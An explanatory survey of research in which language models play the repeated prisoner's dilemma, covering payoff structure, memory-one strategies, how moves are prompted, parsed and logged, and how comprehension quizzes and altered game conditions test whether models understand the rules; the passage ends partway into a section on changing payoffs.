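# Checking rule comprehension and inferring strategies from language models' moves in repeated games

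## Repeated games, strategies and how a language model's moves are recorded

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, but both players earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. The game dates from 1950, and economists and biologists have used it ever since to study how self-interested parties come to cooperate, usually by having the same two players play many rounds.

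In recent years, researchers have had large language models play repeated games. A program describes the game to the model in text, asks for a move, records the answer as C (cooperate) or D (defect), and repeats. Researchers then look for signs of trust, retaliation or calculation in the recorded moves. But a D may not be evidence of any of these, because the model may have misunderstood the payoffs or lost track of earlier rounds, or the program may have recorded the wrong letter.

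### The game and its payoffs

Four payoffs, traditionally labelled T, R, P and S, define the game. T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects while the other cooperates. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P is the punishment for mutual defection, and S is the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. The usual values are 5, 3, 1 and 0, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in his computer tournaments around 1980.

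| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 (other gets 3) | 0 (other gets 5) |
| **Player defects** | 5 (other gets 0) | 1 (other gets 1) |

Defecting scores 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it is always the better move in a single round. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. For the repeated game, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, add the condition T + S < 2R, which ensures that two players do better by cooperating steadily than by taking turns exploiting each other. These payoffs meet the condition because 5 + 0 < 2 × 3.

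In a repeated game, defecting now can reduce a player's later points. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability δ, and the other player cooperates until the first defection, then defects in every later round. Someone who always cooperates expects 3/(1 − δ) points in total. Someone who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every round after it, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good whenever δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which is one half with these payoffs. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, give their model a continuation probability of 70%. At that value, always cooperating against such an opponent earns an expected 10 points, and always defecting earns about 7.3.

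Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium of the repeated game, a result whose general form is called the folk theorem. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, because neither gains by cooperating alone, so a defection in a repeated game is not necessarily an error.

In a known last round, defecting pays more whatever the other player does, just as in the one-round game, because no later rounds follow. If both players expect defection in round ten, they have no future cooperation to protect in round nine, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, tested this by pairing five models with one another for ten rounds. When the prompt said that the game would last *at least* ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout. When it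 said exactly ten rounds, four of the five still cooperated throughout, and GPT-5 defected only in the last round. The other four would have scored more by defecting in round ten, so a recorded C can be as hard to explain as a recorded D.

Experimenters end their games in different ways. Singh and colleagues ran one version with 50 rounds, known in advance, and another with a 5% chance of stopping after each round. *The Memory Curse* (2026) uses a 99% chance of continuing. Tirapongprasert and colleagues always play 30 rounds, although a game with a true 70% chance of continuing would last that long only about once in 30,000 tries. Defecting in round ten may therefore be the standard game-theoretic choice in one of these designs but reduce a player's total payoff in another.

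### Strategies and the memory-one notation

A strategy is a rule that gives a player's next move, or the probability of each move, for every possible history. Each round has four possible outcomes, so by the start of round ten there are 4⁹, or 262,144, possible histories, and a full strategy covers all of them. A move sequence is the round-by-round record of what both players did in one game, so it includes only one of those histories.

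Researchers often consider only memory-one strategies, in which the next move depends only on the previous round. Five numbers describe such a strategy completely: the probability of cooperating in the opening round, and the probabilities of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes, written p(CC), p(CD), p(DC) and p(DD). The first letter is the player's own move and the second is the other player's, so p(CD) is the probability of cooperating after a round in which the player cooperated and the other defected. Reading the letters in the wrong order turns tit-for-tat, defined below, into a strategy that repeats the player's own last move.

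Pal and colleagues give the standard strategies in this form:

| Strategy | Opening | p(CC) | p(CD) | p(DC) | p(DD) | In words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Cooperate whatever happens |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Defect whatever happens |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Cooperate first, then copy the other's last move |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | q | 1 | q | Tit-for-tat, but let a defection pass with small probability q |
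| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Cooperate until the other defects, then defect for good |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Repeat the last move if it earned T or R, otherwise change it |
| Forgiver | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Answer a defection with one defection, then cooperate again |

The row for win-stay lose-shift follows from the payoffs. The player repeats its last move after a win (3 or 5) and switches after a loss (0 or 1). It therefore plays C after mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and D after a round in which only one player defected.

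Grim trigger can be written as a row of numbers based only on the last round, even though its rule concerns a defection at any time in the past. Once the other player defects, a grim player keeps defecting, so no later round can be CC, and it is enough to check whether the last round was CC. The row of numbers can stop matching the rule after an execution error, which is a move that departs from the strategy the player is supposed to follow. Suppose a grim player defects by accident against a steady cooperator. Under the rule in words, the player cooperates again in the next round because the other player has not defected, but under the row of numbers the player never cooperates again because the previous round was DC.

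The more lenient strategies in the table are also designed to deal with errors. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the two will alternate defections until another mistake breaks the pattern. Generous tit-for-tat can break it by occasionally cooperating after the other player defects. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) defined Forgiver in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* for a version of the game in which the players take turns, and Pal and colleagues apply it to simultaneous moves. Because Forgiver is lenient, it receives the sucker's payoff every second round against a player who always defects.

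Some rows differ in only one entry. Grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift differ only after mutual defection, and win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver differ only after the player has defected while the other cooperated. If a game never reaches the outcome where two strategies differ, it gives no evidence about which of them a player is following.

### One round, from prompt to log

The appendix to *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) contains a complete prompt from an experiment in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 each played games of 100 rounds. The prompt is a convenient example of a single round.

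The prompt has three parts. The first stays the same in every round. It lists the four payoff combinations in sentences, gives the total number of rounds, and sets the objective of getting as many points as possible in the long run. The second part changes every round and gives both players' recent moves and points, some running totals, and the current round number. In the published example, the current round is 7 and the history covers rounds 2 to 6. The totals include only those five rounds, although the players have completed six, so a reader could be unsure what "in total" refers to. The third part asks for a move and specifies the answer's format, a small structured record with one field for the action and another for the reason.

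The model then replies in text. A parser, a short piece of code, looks for the move in the reply and converts it to C or D. The program pairs that letter with the opponent's move, calculates the points and appends the result to the log. Fontana and colleagues treat only this sequence of pairs as the final product of a game, leaving out the model's stated reason. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loop, repeated ten times. The program combines the rules, history and question into a prompt, then adds the answers and scores to the history.

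In a loop like this, the model carries nothing over from one call to the next, so its only information about earlier rounds is what the prompt contains. That depends on the memory window, the number of most recent rounds that the experimenters choose to show. Fontana and colleagues chose a window of ten rounds, as did Tirapongprasert and colleagues. Singh and colleagues include the whole history.

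The required form of the reply varies just as much. Tirapongprasert and colleagues let the model reason at length and ask for a closing line that begins "FINAL ACTION". Pal and colleagues ask for a single character with no explanation. In *Skill Issue* (2026), the players first exchange free-form messages, and each decision message must then contain either "cooperate" or "defect" in square brackets.

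The model does not always see those words. The options are L and R in the experiment by Pal and colleagues, and B and Y, for blue and yellow, in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026). Experimenters use such labels so that the model will not recognise a famous game and recite what it has read about it. They attach the label "defection" afterwards. A *recorded defection* is therefore a move logged as defection, whatever produced it.

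Payoffs can also be presented differently. The prompt in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the original story and gives the payoffs as prison sentences. Each player gets one year if both cooperate and three if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets none and the cooperator gets five. The prompt also states that fewer years are better. If a model overlooked this and treated years as points, cooperating would score higher whatever the other player did (1 against 0 if the other cooperated, and 5 against 3 if the other defected). The model would then cooperate throughout, and its log would look like a record of consistent goodwill.

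### Four readings of one record

Take a made-up game with the standard payoffs and no announced end:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | C | C | C | D | D | D |
| Opponent | C | C | D | C | C | C |

The opponent defects once, in round 3, and the model doesn't cooperate again. Akata and colleagues saw similar behavior from GPT-4. When it played against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in every later round, GPT-4 never went back to cooperating. They had to ask whether GPT-4 had failed to understand that the other player wanted to cooperate, or had understood this and kept defecting anyway.

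The model may have chosen a strategy and followed it. Grim trigger prescribes exactly these six moves. So does win-stay lose-shift, because the model loses in round 3, switches to D and then earns 5 every round. The two strategies are observationally equivalent against this opponent, meaning that they prescribe the same moves. A tit-for-tat or Forgiver player would have returned to C in round 5. Plain opportunism would also fit, since the three defections earned 15 points and cooperation would have earned 9.

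The record could also come from a misread rule or history. A model trying to play tit-for-tat might mistake round 3 for the most recent round each time it reads the list. It would then defect in rounds 4, 5 and 6 in response to the defection in round 3. A model that misread the rules as ending the game after round 6, and began defecting early for that reason, would produce the same record.

The model can also get the rules and the history right but be wrong about the other player. After round 3, it might infer that the opponent moves at random. Defecting is the best reply to a random opponent, because that opponent's future moves don't depend on the model's moves. If the opponent is actually patient and will retaliate after a fourth defection, the inference is false, but nothing in the first six rounds reveals this. Tirapongprasert and colleagues report a similar mistake. A 14-billion-parameter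 reasoning model from DeepSeek often mistook a tit-for-tat opponent for one that always defects, and then defected more itself.

The last possibility is that the model never chose D. It may have answered "cooperate" in round 4, in a reply that also discussed defecting, and the parser may have picked up the wrong word. The error would then carry over into the next prompt, which the program builds from the log. In round 5 the model would read that it had defected in round 4 and would choose its next move based on that false history.

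## Questions that test whether the agent knows the payoffs, the round and the history

The simplest way to find out whether a model has misread the rules or the history is to ask it comprehension questions. These are questions about the rules, the round or the history whose correct answers a program can compute from the prompt or the game log, such as "How many points does player A get if A defects and B cooperates?" The question "Why did you defect in round 4?" is not a comprehension question, because the log contains nothing to check the answer against.

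Fontana and colleagues wrote a set of such questions because they could not tell from the moves alone whether a model had understood the prompt. Earlier researchers had asked models to explain their moves, but a model that has misunderstood the game can make up an explanation afterwards.

### Building, asking and scoring a question

Each question starts as a template with blanks, such as "Which action did player X play in round i?" In every round, the program fills the blanks with every valid combination. In round 7, this template produces 12 questions, one for each player in each of the six past rounds. The program then sends the model its usual prompt, including the rules and history, but replaces the request for a move with a question. Accuracy is the share of replies that match the correct answer.

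The inventory has eight templates in three groups. The last column of the table below gives the correct answers for the earlier example prompt, in which the current round is 7 and the history covers rounds 2 to 6.

| Group | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | What are the lowest and highest payoffs in a single round? | 0 and 5 |
| Rules | Which actions may player A play? | Cooperate, Defect |
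| Rules | What does A get if A defects and B cooperates? | 5 |
| Time | What is the current round? | 7 |
| Time | What did A play in round 5? | Defect |
| Time | How many points did A collect in round 5? | 5 |
| State | How many times did A cooperate? | 2 |
| State | What is A's total payoff so far? | 7 |

The two state answers are correct only if the scorer uses the prompt as the answer key, and the prompt leaves out round 1. A's real total could be 7, 8, 10 or 12, so a program that scored against the log would mark 7 as wrong unless A earned nothing in that round. The prompt is the fairer key for testing comprehension, since the model can't know what it wasn't shown, but the log is better for checking whether the model's picture of the game matches what happened.

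Short memory windows make this problem worse. In a 100-round game, a program that asks about all earlier rounds in each round will ask 4,950 questions about each player's moves. If the prompt shows only the last ten rounds, it contains the answers to 945 of them.

### What the early models knew

Fontana and colleagues ran the quiz in three 100-round games against an opponent that moved at random. They asked the questions in every round, including those about all past rounds. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 answered most types of question with an accuracy between 0.8 and 1.0. The precision of these figures is unclear because the text describes three games, while the chart captions give confidence intervals from 100 games.

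They had also used the same questions to write the prompt. They tried several versions on Llama 2 and kept the one that got the best answers, so Llama 2's accuracy may be somewhat inflated. The results for Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 are better evidence, since both did very well on the prompt without further changes.

Adding running totals to the prompt helped Llama 2 most. An early version listed each round's moves and points without totals, and Llama 2 did much worse on the two state questions because it had to add up the history itself. With the totals, its accuracy was close to perfect, but it only had to find a number and copy it, so this is weak evidence that it could keep track of a game. Providing totals may be enough for an experimenter who wants to rule out arithmetic errors, but it doesn't help with quantities that the prompt leaves out, such as how often the opponent returned to cooperation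 after defecting.

Fontana and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason in steps before it answers. They ended the prompt with one of two standard phrases, "Let's think step by step" or a longer variant. Neither phrase improved Llama 2's answers, and the researchers did not run this comparison on the other two models.

These results are now old, though the scores have dated more than the method. Many newer models reason at length before answering without any such phrase, so the failure of two added sentences to help Llama 2 is weak evidence about them.

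### Later results from Bologna

In *The Agent's Dilemma*, a 2024–25 master's thesis at the University of Bologna, Cremonini questioned two newer but small models, GPT-4o-mini and Ministral-8B. The models played games of 10 or 20 rounds against an opponent that always cooperated, always defected or played tit-for-tat. The prompt used the prison story, with sentences of 0, 5, 10 or 15 years. Cremonini also varied which sentence each outcome carried, so only a third of the payoff tables were true prisoner's dilemmas.

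After every round the model answered four questions: what its partner would do next, how many rounds it had played, the longest and shortest sentences it could get from the round, and how many years it had received so far. The first question tests what the model predicts its partner will do, and the other three test comprehension.

Cremonini compared a plain model with two more elaborate agents. One could call a software tool, presented as a telephone line to a lawyer, that recommended a move. The other consisted of two copies of the model, a suspect and a lawyer, who debated before the suspect answered. These are the shares of correct answers, averaged over both models:

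| Question | Plain model | With tool | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's next move | 79% | 64% | 49% |
| Rounds played | 99% | 77% | 71% |
| Longest sentence | 92% | 88% | 67% |
| Shortest sentence | 64% | 76% | 48% |
| Total years so far | 46% | 63% | 35% |

Cremonini asked how many rounds had been played as a control. The history supplied with each question showed the answer, so a model that gets it wrong is probably struggling with everything else in the prompt too. The plain model almost never missed it, but the more elaborate agents missed it more than a fifth of the time. Adding parts to an agent can apparently make it miss facts that the underlying model reads without trouble. In the debate version, this could easily happen with the payoffs, because only the lawyer saw them and only the suspect could give the final answer.

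The wording of the question may partly explain the low score for the shortest prison sentence. It asked for the maximum and minimum number of years "you may get from this round". Under the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a model that expected its partner to defect could reasonably answer 15 and 10, the only sentences it could then receive. The scorer would mark 15 as right and 10 as wrong. Cremonini did not test this explanation, but he found the models pessimistic about partners who always cooperated.

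The most useful result comes from the question about the total number of years. The plain GPT-4o-mini was almost always right against the opponents that always cooperated or played tit-for-tat, but it did extremely poorly against the one that always defected. An average across opponents could hide this failure, because a model that was right every time against two opponents and never against the third would still average 67%.

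The likely reason is that the sums were harder. GPT-4o-mini practically never defected first, so its games against cooperative opponents repeated the same round. With prisoner's dilemma payoffs, eight rounds of mutual cooperation add up to 8 × 5 = 40 years. Against a constant defector, a player who cooperates once and then defects gets 15 years in the first round and 10 in each later round, or 85 after eight rounds, and the model had to work this out from a list of moves with no running total. The model therefore got the totals wrong in the games where it had most reason to defect, and a quiz run only against cooperative opponents would have missed the problem.

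Nanni's *Prompt Sensitivity to Context in LLM Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, a second Bologna thesis from the same academic year, uses the debating agents and the same questions but tells the story as a prison interrogation, a strategic game or a business decision. Averaged over the two models, the prison results match Cremonini's debate column to within about a percentage point, so the two theses probably report the same runs and aren't independent replications.

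The framing changed how accurately the models answered. GPT-4o-mini gave the correct number of rounds 95% of the time in the prison story and 68% in the business story. It identified the maximum payoff more often than the minimum in the prison story (83% against 65%), but less often in the strategic game (54% against 82%), although the correct values were 15 and 0 in every framing. Ministral-8B gave the correct number of rounds only about half the time.

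Nanni also counted replies that did not fit the required format, such as a sentence in place of a number. These replies make a big difference to how the results look:

| GPT-4o-mini, total so far | Correct | Wrong format | Correct among usable replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison | 43% | 18% | 53% |
| Strategic game | 46% | 44% | 83% |
| Business | 37% | 51% | 75% |

Models did worst on the total in the business story by plain accuracy (first column), but in the prison story when only replies with a usable answer are counted (last column, calculated from Nanni's figures). The usable replies may have come from easier rounds, so the last column isn't a true measure of comprehension either. But a researcher who reports only the first column can't tell whether models add incorrectly or fail to answer. Nanni saw many replies without an answer, because the debate often drifted into advice about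 the next move.

### Sub-skill tests in a resource-sharing game

Researchers have used similar tests outside the prisoner's dilemma. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a resource such as a fish stock. The copies can talk to one another, and each month, for at most 12 months, they decide how much to take. If they take too much, the stock collapses.

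Outside the simulation, the researchers gave each model four tests of 150 problems, which they generated from templates with varying numbers and scored against known answers. They then checked how well each model's accuracy predicted how long its groups kept the resource alive. R² is the share of the variation in survival time that a linear fit on test accuracy explains.

| Test | What the model has to do | R² |
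|---|---|---|
| Simulation dynamics | Work out basic consequences of the rules | 0.69 |
| Sustainable action | Choose a sustainable harvest on its own | 0.92 |
| Threshold, assumption given | Calculate the safe harvest if everyone takes the same amount | 0.76 |
| Threshold, beliefs needed | Calculate it after estimating what the others will take | 0.82 |

The sustainable-action test has the highest R² but is the least informative about comprehension. A model that picks too large a harvest may have miscalculated, or it may have calculated correctly and still chosen to take more fish, so the test already samples the behavior it is used to predict. The tests of dynamics and of the threshold with a given assumption come closest to measuring comprehension alone, and they have the two lowest R² values.

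General ability could explain those correlations between test scores and survival times, because models that do well at one task tend to do well at others. Of the 13 models in the main results, eight survived less than two months on average, so the other five determine most of the slope. The models were also from the GPT-4o generation and earlier.

A separate experiment by Piatti and colleagues gives stronger evidence that missing knowledge mattered. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Survival time rose by an average of four months. The sentence gave the agents the number they were asked for in the threshold tests, much as the running totals did for Llama 2. It may also have hinted at how the experimenters wanted the agents to behave, so we can't attribute the whole gain to better understanding.

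### Asking without disturbing the game

Testing what a model knows about the game can change that knowledge. If a model answers "I have received 85 years so far" and the program leaves that sentence in the conversation, the model will read it before its next move and have a running total, possibly a wrong one, that it would not otherwise have had. Cremonini suggests that regular questions might stimulate a model's reasoning and improve its later decisions, but he had no matching games without questions for comparison.

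Experimenters can easily avoid this problem with a language model. Each call starts from the prompt alone, so they can ask the question in a separate call and discard the answer. Fontana and colleagues use this method. It wouldn't work with a human player, who would remember the question.

Quizzing a separate copy shows that the model can find a fact when asked, but it may not do so when choosing a move. Good quiz results therefore make a misreading less likely but don't rule it out. To test whether the questions affect play, an experimenter can run half the games with them and half without, then compare the cooperation rates.

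### Guessing, and the fact that a move depends on

A model that guesses on a question with two possible answers is right half the time. If a model knows the answer in a share k of cases and otherwise guesses correctly with probability g, its accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)g, so k = (a − g)/(1 − g). An accuracy of 80% on a two-option question means the model knows the answer 60% of the time. On a question about one of the four payoffs, where g is one quarter, the same accuracy means it knows the answer 73% of the time. Guesses at a point total after 50 rounds are rarely correct, so accuracy on that question is close to k.

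The chance of a lucky answer also depends on the game. If the opponent picks its moves by coin toss, a model that always answers "Defect" to questions about those moves will be right about half the time, which makes random opponents a good choice for a quiz. But Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds against every random opponent that defected at all, so it could have scored over 70% on questions about its own moves by always answering "Defect".

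Average scores can also mislead because most facts in a history don't affect the next move. A tit-for-tat player needs to know the opponent's last move. In round 50, a quiz about all past rounds has 49 questions about the opponent's moves, and a model could miss the one about round 49 and still score 98%. Other strategies depend on facts that the quizzes left out. A player who plans to defect in the last round has to know how many rounds remain, and neither Fontana and colleagues nor Cremonini asked about that.

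Here is a made-up example. A researcher plays 50 separate games with a model, stops each one at some point, and asks what the other player did in the last round. The model gets 41 right, or 82%. For a proportion p from n independent answers, the Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

With p = 0.82 and n = 50, the interval runs from 69% to 90%, clearly better than a coin toss. It would be wider if the 50 answers came from only five games, because a model that misreads a history once is likely to misread it again. If answers within a game have a correlation of 0.3, ten answers from each of five games carry about as much information as 14 independent answers, and the interval widens to 56%–94%.

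Now split the original 50 answers by what the opponent had really done:

| Opponent's last move | Questions | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 40 | 39 | 87% to almost 100% |
| Cooperate | 10 | 2 | 6% to 51% |

A model that answered "Defect" every time would have scored 80%, so a score of 82% is little evidence that the model read the history. Its errors are also especially misleading. It reported eight of its partner's ten cooperative moves as defections, and if it makes the same mistake while trying to play tit-for-tat, it will defect after each of those eight moves. The log will then show eight unprovoked defections, even though the model was trying to reciprocate.

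Ten questions are too few to settle this, since the interval for the cooperative rounds just reaches 50%. With 40 such questions and the same 20% success rate, the interval would run from about 10% to 35%. Instead of waiting for those rounds to come up in play, the researcher can use a program to write histories that end in cooperation, much as Piatti and colleagues generated their test problems, and ask the model the question as many times as necessary.

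## Tests of comprehension in the moves themselves

A model can answer every question about the payoffs correctly and still choose moves that don't depend on them. To check for this, researchers change one feature of the game, such as the length of the history or the size of the payoffs, and see whether the model's moves change as they should.

### Stating a rule and using it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) measured how often models can define a concept but not apply it. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, psychology and game theory, and the models gave a correct definition 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to judge whether an example fitted the concept, to produce an example of its own, and to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit.

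The models failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of the editing tasks. They judged examples wrongly about 28% of the time, which is reported as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work on people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and also write bad haikus, so one question is enough to reveal the mistake. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, a correct definition doesn't guarantee correct use. Likewise, a model that passes a quiz about a game's payoffs may still fail to apply them correctly when it plays.

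They also asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate call whether its own output fitted the concept. On a scale where 0 means the model always agreed with itself and 1 means it did no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 0.03. This kind of consistency affects how a misunderstanding appears in a record of moves. A model that consistently swaps two payoffs will play like a sensible player of a different game, and its moves may match a named strategy exactly. If its reading of the payoffs changes from one call to the next, its moves will look like noise.

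These models date from early 2025 or before, and no people did the same tasks for comparison. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) gives newer evidence from games in which players lack some information. When the models chose a move, their internal beliefs about the game were often accurate but only weakly influenced the choice. Some models also favored particular option letters. With GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between belief and action largely closed in games with two actions but reopened in games with three. The prisoner's dilemma has two actions, so newer models may show less of this problem there than in games with more.

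### Changing how much history the model sees

An opponent that always defects does not respond to the player's moves, so cooperating only gives up points. A model that has recognised the pattern should defect for the rest of the game, whether the prompt shows the last ten rounds or all of them. Fontana and colleagues tested this in their 100-round games.

Llama 2 moved to steady defection after about five to ten rounds with either kind of prompt. It kept defecting until the end when the prompt included only the last ten rounds, but with the full history it soon began to cooperate again and returned to full cooperation after about round 50, giving up a point every round. The memory window made no difference to Llama 3 or GPT-3.5, although GPT-3.5 took much longer to move towards defection.

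Fontana and colleagues suggest two causes for Llama 2's drift: a general preference for positive ideas such as cooperation, and difficulty extracting useful information from a long prompt. The preference can't explain the result alone, because Llama 2 would have had it in the short-window games too. The long prompt must have played a part, but Llama 2 could have either misread the history or read it correctly and given it little weight.

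Llama 2's high quiz scores don't rule out a misread history, since they come from the final version of the prompt and may not apply to a history of 60 or 90 rounds. A more direct check would be to stop a full-history game at round 60 and ask what the opponent did in the last round. If Llama 2 answered "Defect" and then cooperated, misreading the history would be an unlikely explanation.

The researchers then used a ten-round window for their main experiments because it produced the behavior they expected. Llama 2's later defection against hostile opponents is weaker evidence of understanding because they had chosen the window partly for that result. A short window also limits the strategies a model can follow. Suppose the opponent defects only in round 3. In round 14, the prompt shows only rounds 4 to 13, so if the model were trying to play grim trigger, the prompt would include its own defections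 but not the opponent's defection that triggered them.

Singh and colleagues instead changed the opponent, replacing one classical strategy with another mid-game. A model that follows the history should adjust. They report that the models adapted more slowly than humans, but also that the models changed strategy 24.5 rounds earlier, so it is unclear which adapted faster. Even if the models were slower, that could be a sensible precaution, because one or two unusual moves may be mistakes.

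### Announcing the last round

A model's move in a known last round is the clearest test of whether it uses the round count, because a model that maximizes only its own points should defect in that round whatever the other player does.

GPT-5 passed this test in the ten-round games by Pal and colleagues. It defected in round ten when the prompt announced the end, and never defected when the end was open. It very likely had to use the round count to do this.

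Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 cooperated in both versions, which is much harder to interpret. They may have failed to account for the end of the game, or accounted for it and still preferred to cooperate. They may also not have been aiming to maximise points. The prompt for the first experiment by Pal and colleagues calls the points a reward but doesn't include an instruction to maximise them. When the researchers added that instruction, three of these four models switched to almost constant defection.

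Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran a larger test with 25 models, which were told the game would last ten rounds. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated almost every time in round one and about 57% of the time in round ten. Gemini 3 Pro started at 87%, stayed above 54% through round nine, and fell to zero in round ten. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round.

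Gemini 3 Pro's sudden drop in cooperation is good evidence that it used the round count. GPT-5 Nano also defected in round ten, but it had defected in every earlier round, so we can't tell from its last move whether it knew the game was ending. A last-round test is informative only for models that are still cooperating shortly before the end.

The Claude models cooperated in the last round far more often than human players, who do so about 10% to 20% of the time. Affonso thinks the models may value cooperation for its own sake, and notes that they mention fairness and mutual benefit in their reasoning even in the last round. He can't rule out that they don't apply backward induction. But a model needs backward induction only to decide what to do in round nine and earlier. In round ten, it only has to compare two payoffs, so a failure at long chains of reasoning wouldn't explain why it cooperates.

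The 57% is also an average over many opponents, including some that defect from the start. A model that reciprocates would have stopped cooperating with those opponents long before round ten. A better measure would be how often a model cooperates in the last round after both players cooperated in round nine.

A flaw in the experiment can make models look as if they failed to plan ahead. In an earlier version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) compared models' cooperation with the backward-induction prediction of constant defection. Every game lasted 15 rounds, and average cooperation stayed between about 89% and 95% through the last one. They later withdrew the comparison because the prompt gave only the current round number and never the total, so the models could not have known that the game was about to end.

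Comparing a model's moves with people's doesn't show whether the model understands the rules either. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), only three of twelve models reproduced the decline in cooperation that people show over a repeated dilemma, and none had an overall cooperation rate inside the human range of 20% to 50%. A simple learning program cooperated in 42% of rounds, which is within that range. Programs of this type just repeat actions that have scored well, so a model could match the human rate without understanding the rules.

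### Changing the chance of another round

In games without a fixed end, experimenters can change the probability that the game stops after each round. A higher probability doesn't always change which strategy is best. With the standard payoffs, cooperating with a grim-trigger player is at least as good as always defecting if the stopping probability is 50% or less.

Pal and colleagues told their models that the game would stop with a probability of 1%, 10%, 20% or 50%, and asked for a move after every possible outcome of the previous round. Llama 3.3 played grim trigger at all four probabilities and Claude Sonnet 4 played Forgiver at all four, but this lack of response to the stopping probability means something different for each model.

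Grim trigger remains an equilibrium strategy at all four values, so Llama 3.3 had no need to change. Forgiver is harder to defend, because an opponent gains by always defecting against it whenever the game has any chance of stopping. That opponent earns 5 and 1 in alternate rounds. If the game continues with probability δ, the opponent expects (5 + δ)/(1 − δ²) points in total, compared with 3/(1 − δ) from cooperating. With a 1% chance of stopping, the opponent gains about 1 point on a total of 300, so Claude's failure to adjust hardly matters. With a 50% chance, the opponent expects 7.3 points from defecting and 6 from cooperating.

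Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 became less cooperative as the stopping probability rose, as Pal and colleagues expected. Yet neither model's strategy was an equilibrium at any of the four probabilities tested. Whether a model responds in the right direction therefore doesn't show whether its strategy is good.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini in tournaments against ten classical strategies, with stopping probabilities of 10%, 25% and 75%, the last of which is above the 50% threshold. The second and third columns below give the expected points against a grim-trigger player, calculated without the tournament's limit of 30 rounds per match. The last two columns give the share of moves on which each model cooperated.

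| Chance of stopping | Always cooperate | Always defect | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's cooperation collapsed where it should in theory, while GPT-4o-mini's rose. The researchers ran each tournament only once, and successful players multiplied between phases, so the models faced different opponents as well as different stopping probabilities. The difference in opponents can't explain Gemini's result, though. With a 75% chance of stopping, a match lasts 1.3 rounds on average, so about three-quarters of moves are opening moves, which Gemini chose before seeing the opponent act.

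Short matches can also explain GPT-4o-mini's increase in cooperation. It had fewer defections to respond to, so its overall cooperation rate could rise without any change in strategy. After being exploited, it cooperated 16% of the time in the 10% tournament, 19% in the 25% tournament and 17% in the 75% tournament. The last figure comes from only about six cases, but it gives no sign that the model became more forgiving. This conflicts with Payne and Alloui-Cros's description of its play in the 75% tournament as unconditional cooperation.

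GPT-4o-mini still failed to adjust its opening move. The prompt asked for reasoning before each move, and in one reply the model correctly put the chance of the game ending at 75%. It then cooperated, reasoning that this could "foster trust" and lead to more cooperative rounds, and that cooperation yields a higher total over multiple rounds. The second reason is weak because most matches last only one round. If this reasoning reflects how the model chose, it understood the rule but misapplied it. But a model that simply tended to cooperate would have made the same move.

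### Changing the payoffs

Experimenters can also raise the payoff for defecting. Pal and colleagues set the payoffs to 10 for mutual cooperation, 0 for cooperating with a defector, 10 + x for defecting against a cooperator and x for mutual defection. They raised x from 0 to 10. A model that uses the payoffs should cooperate less as x rises.

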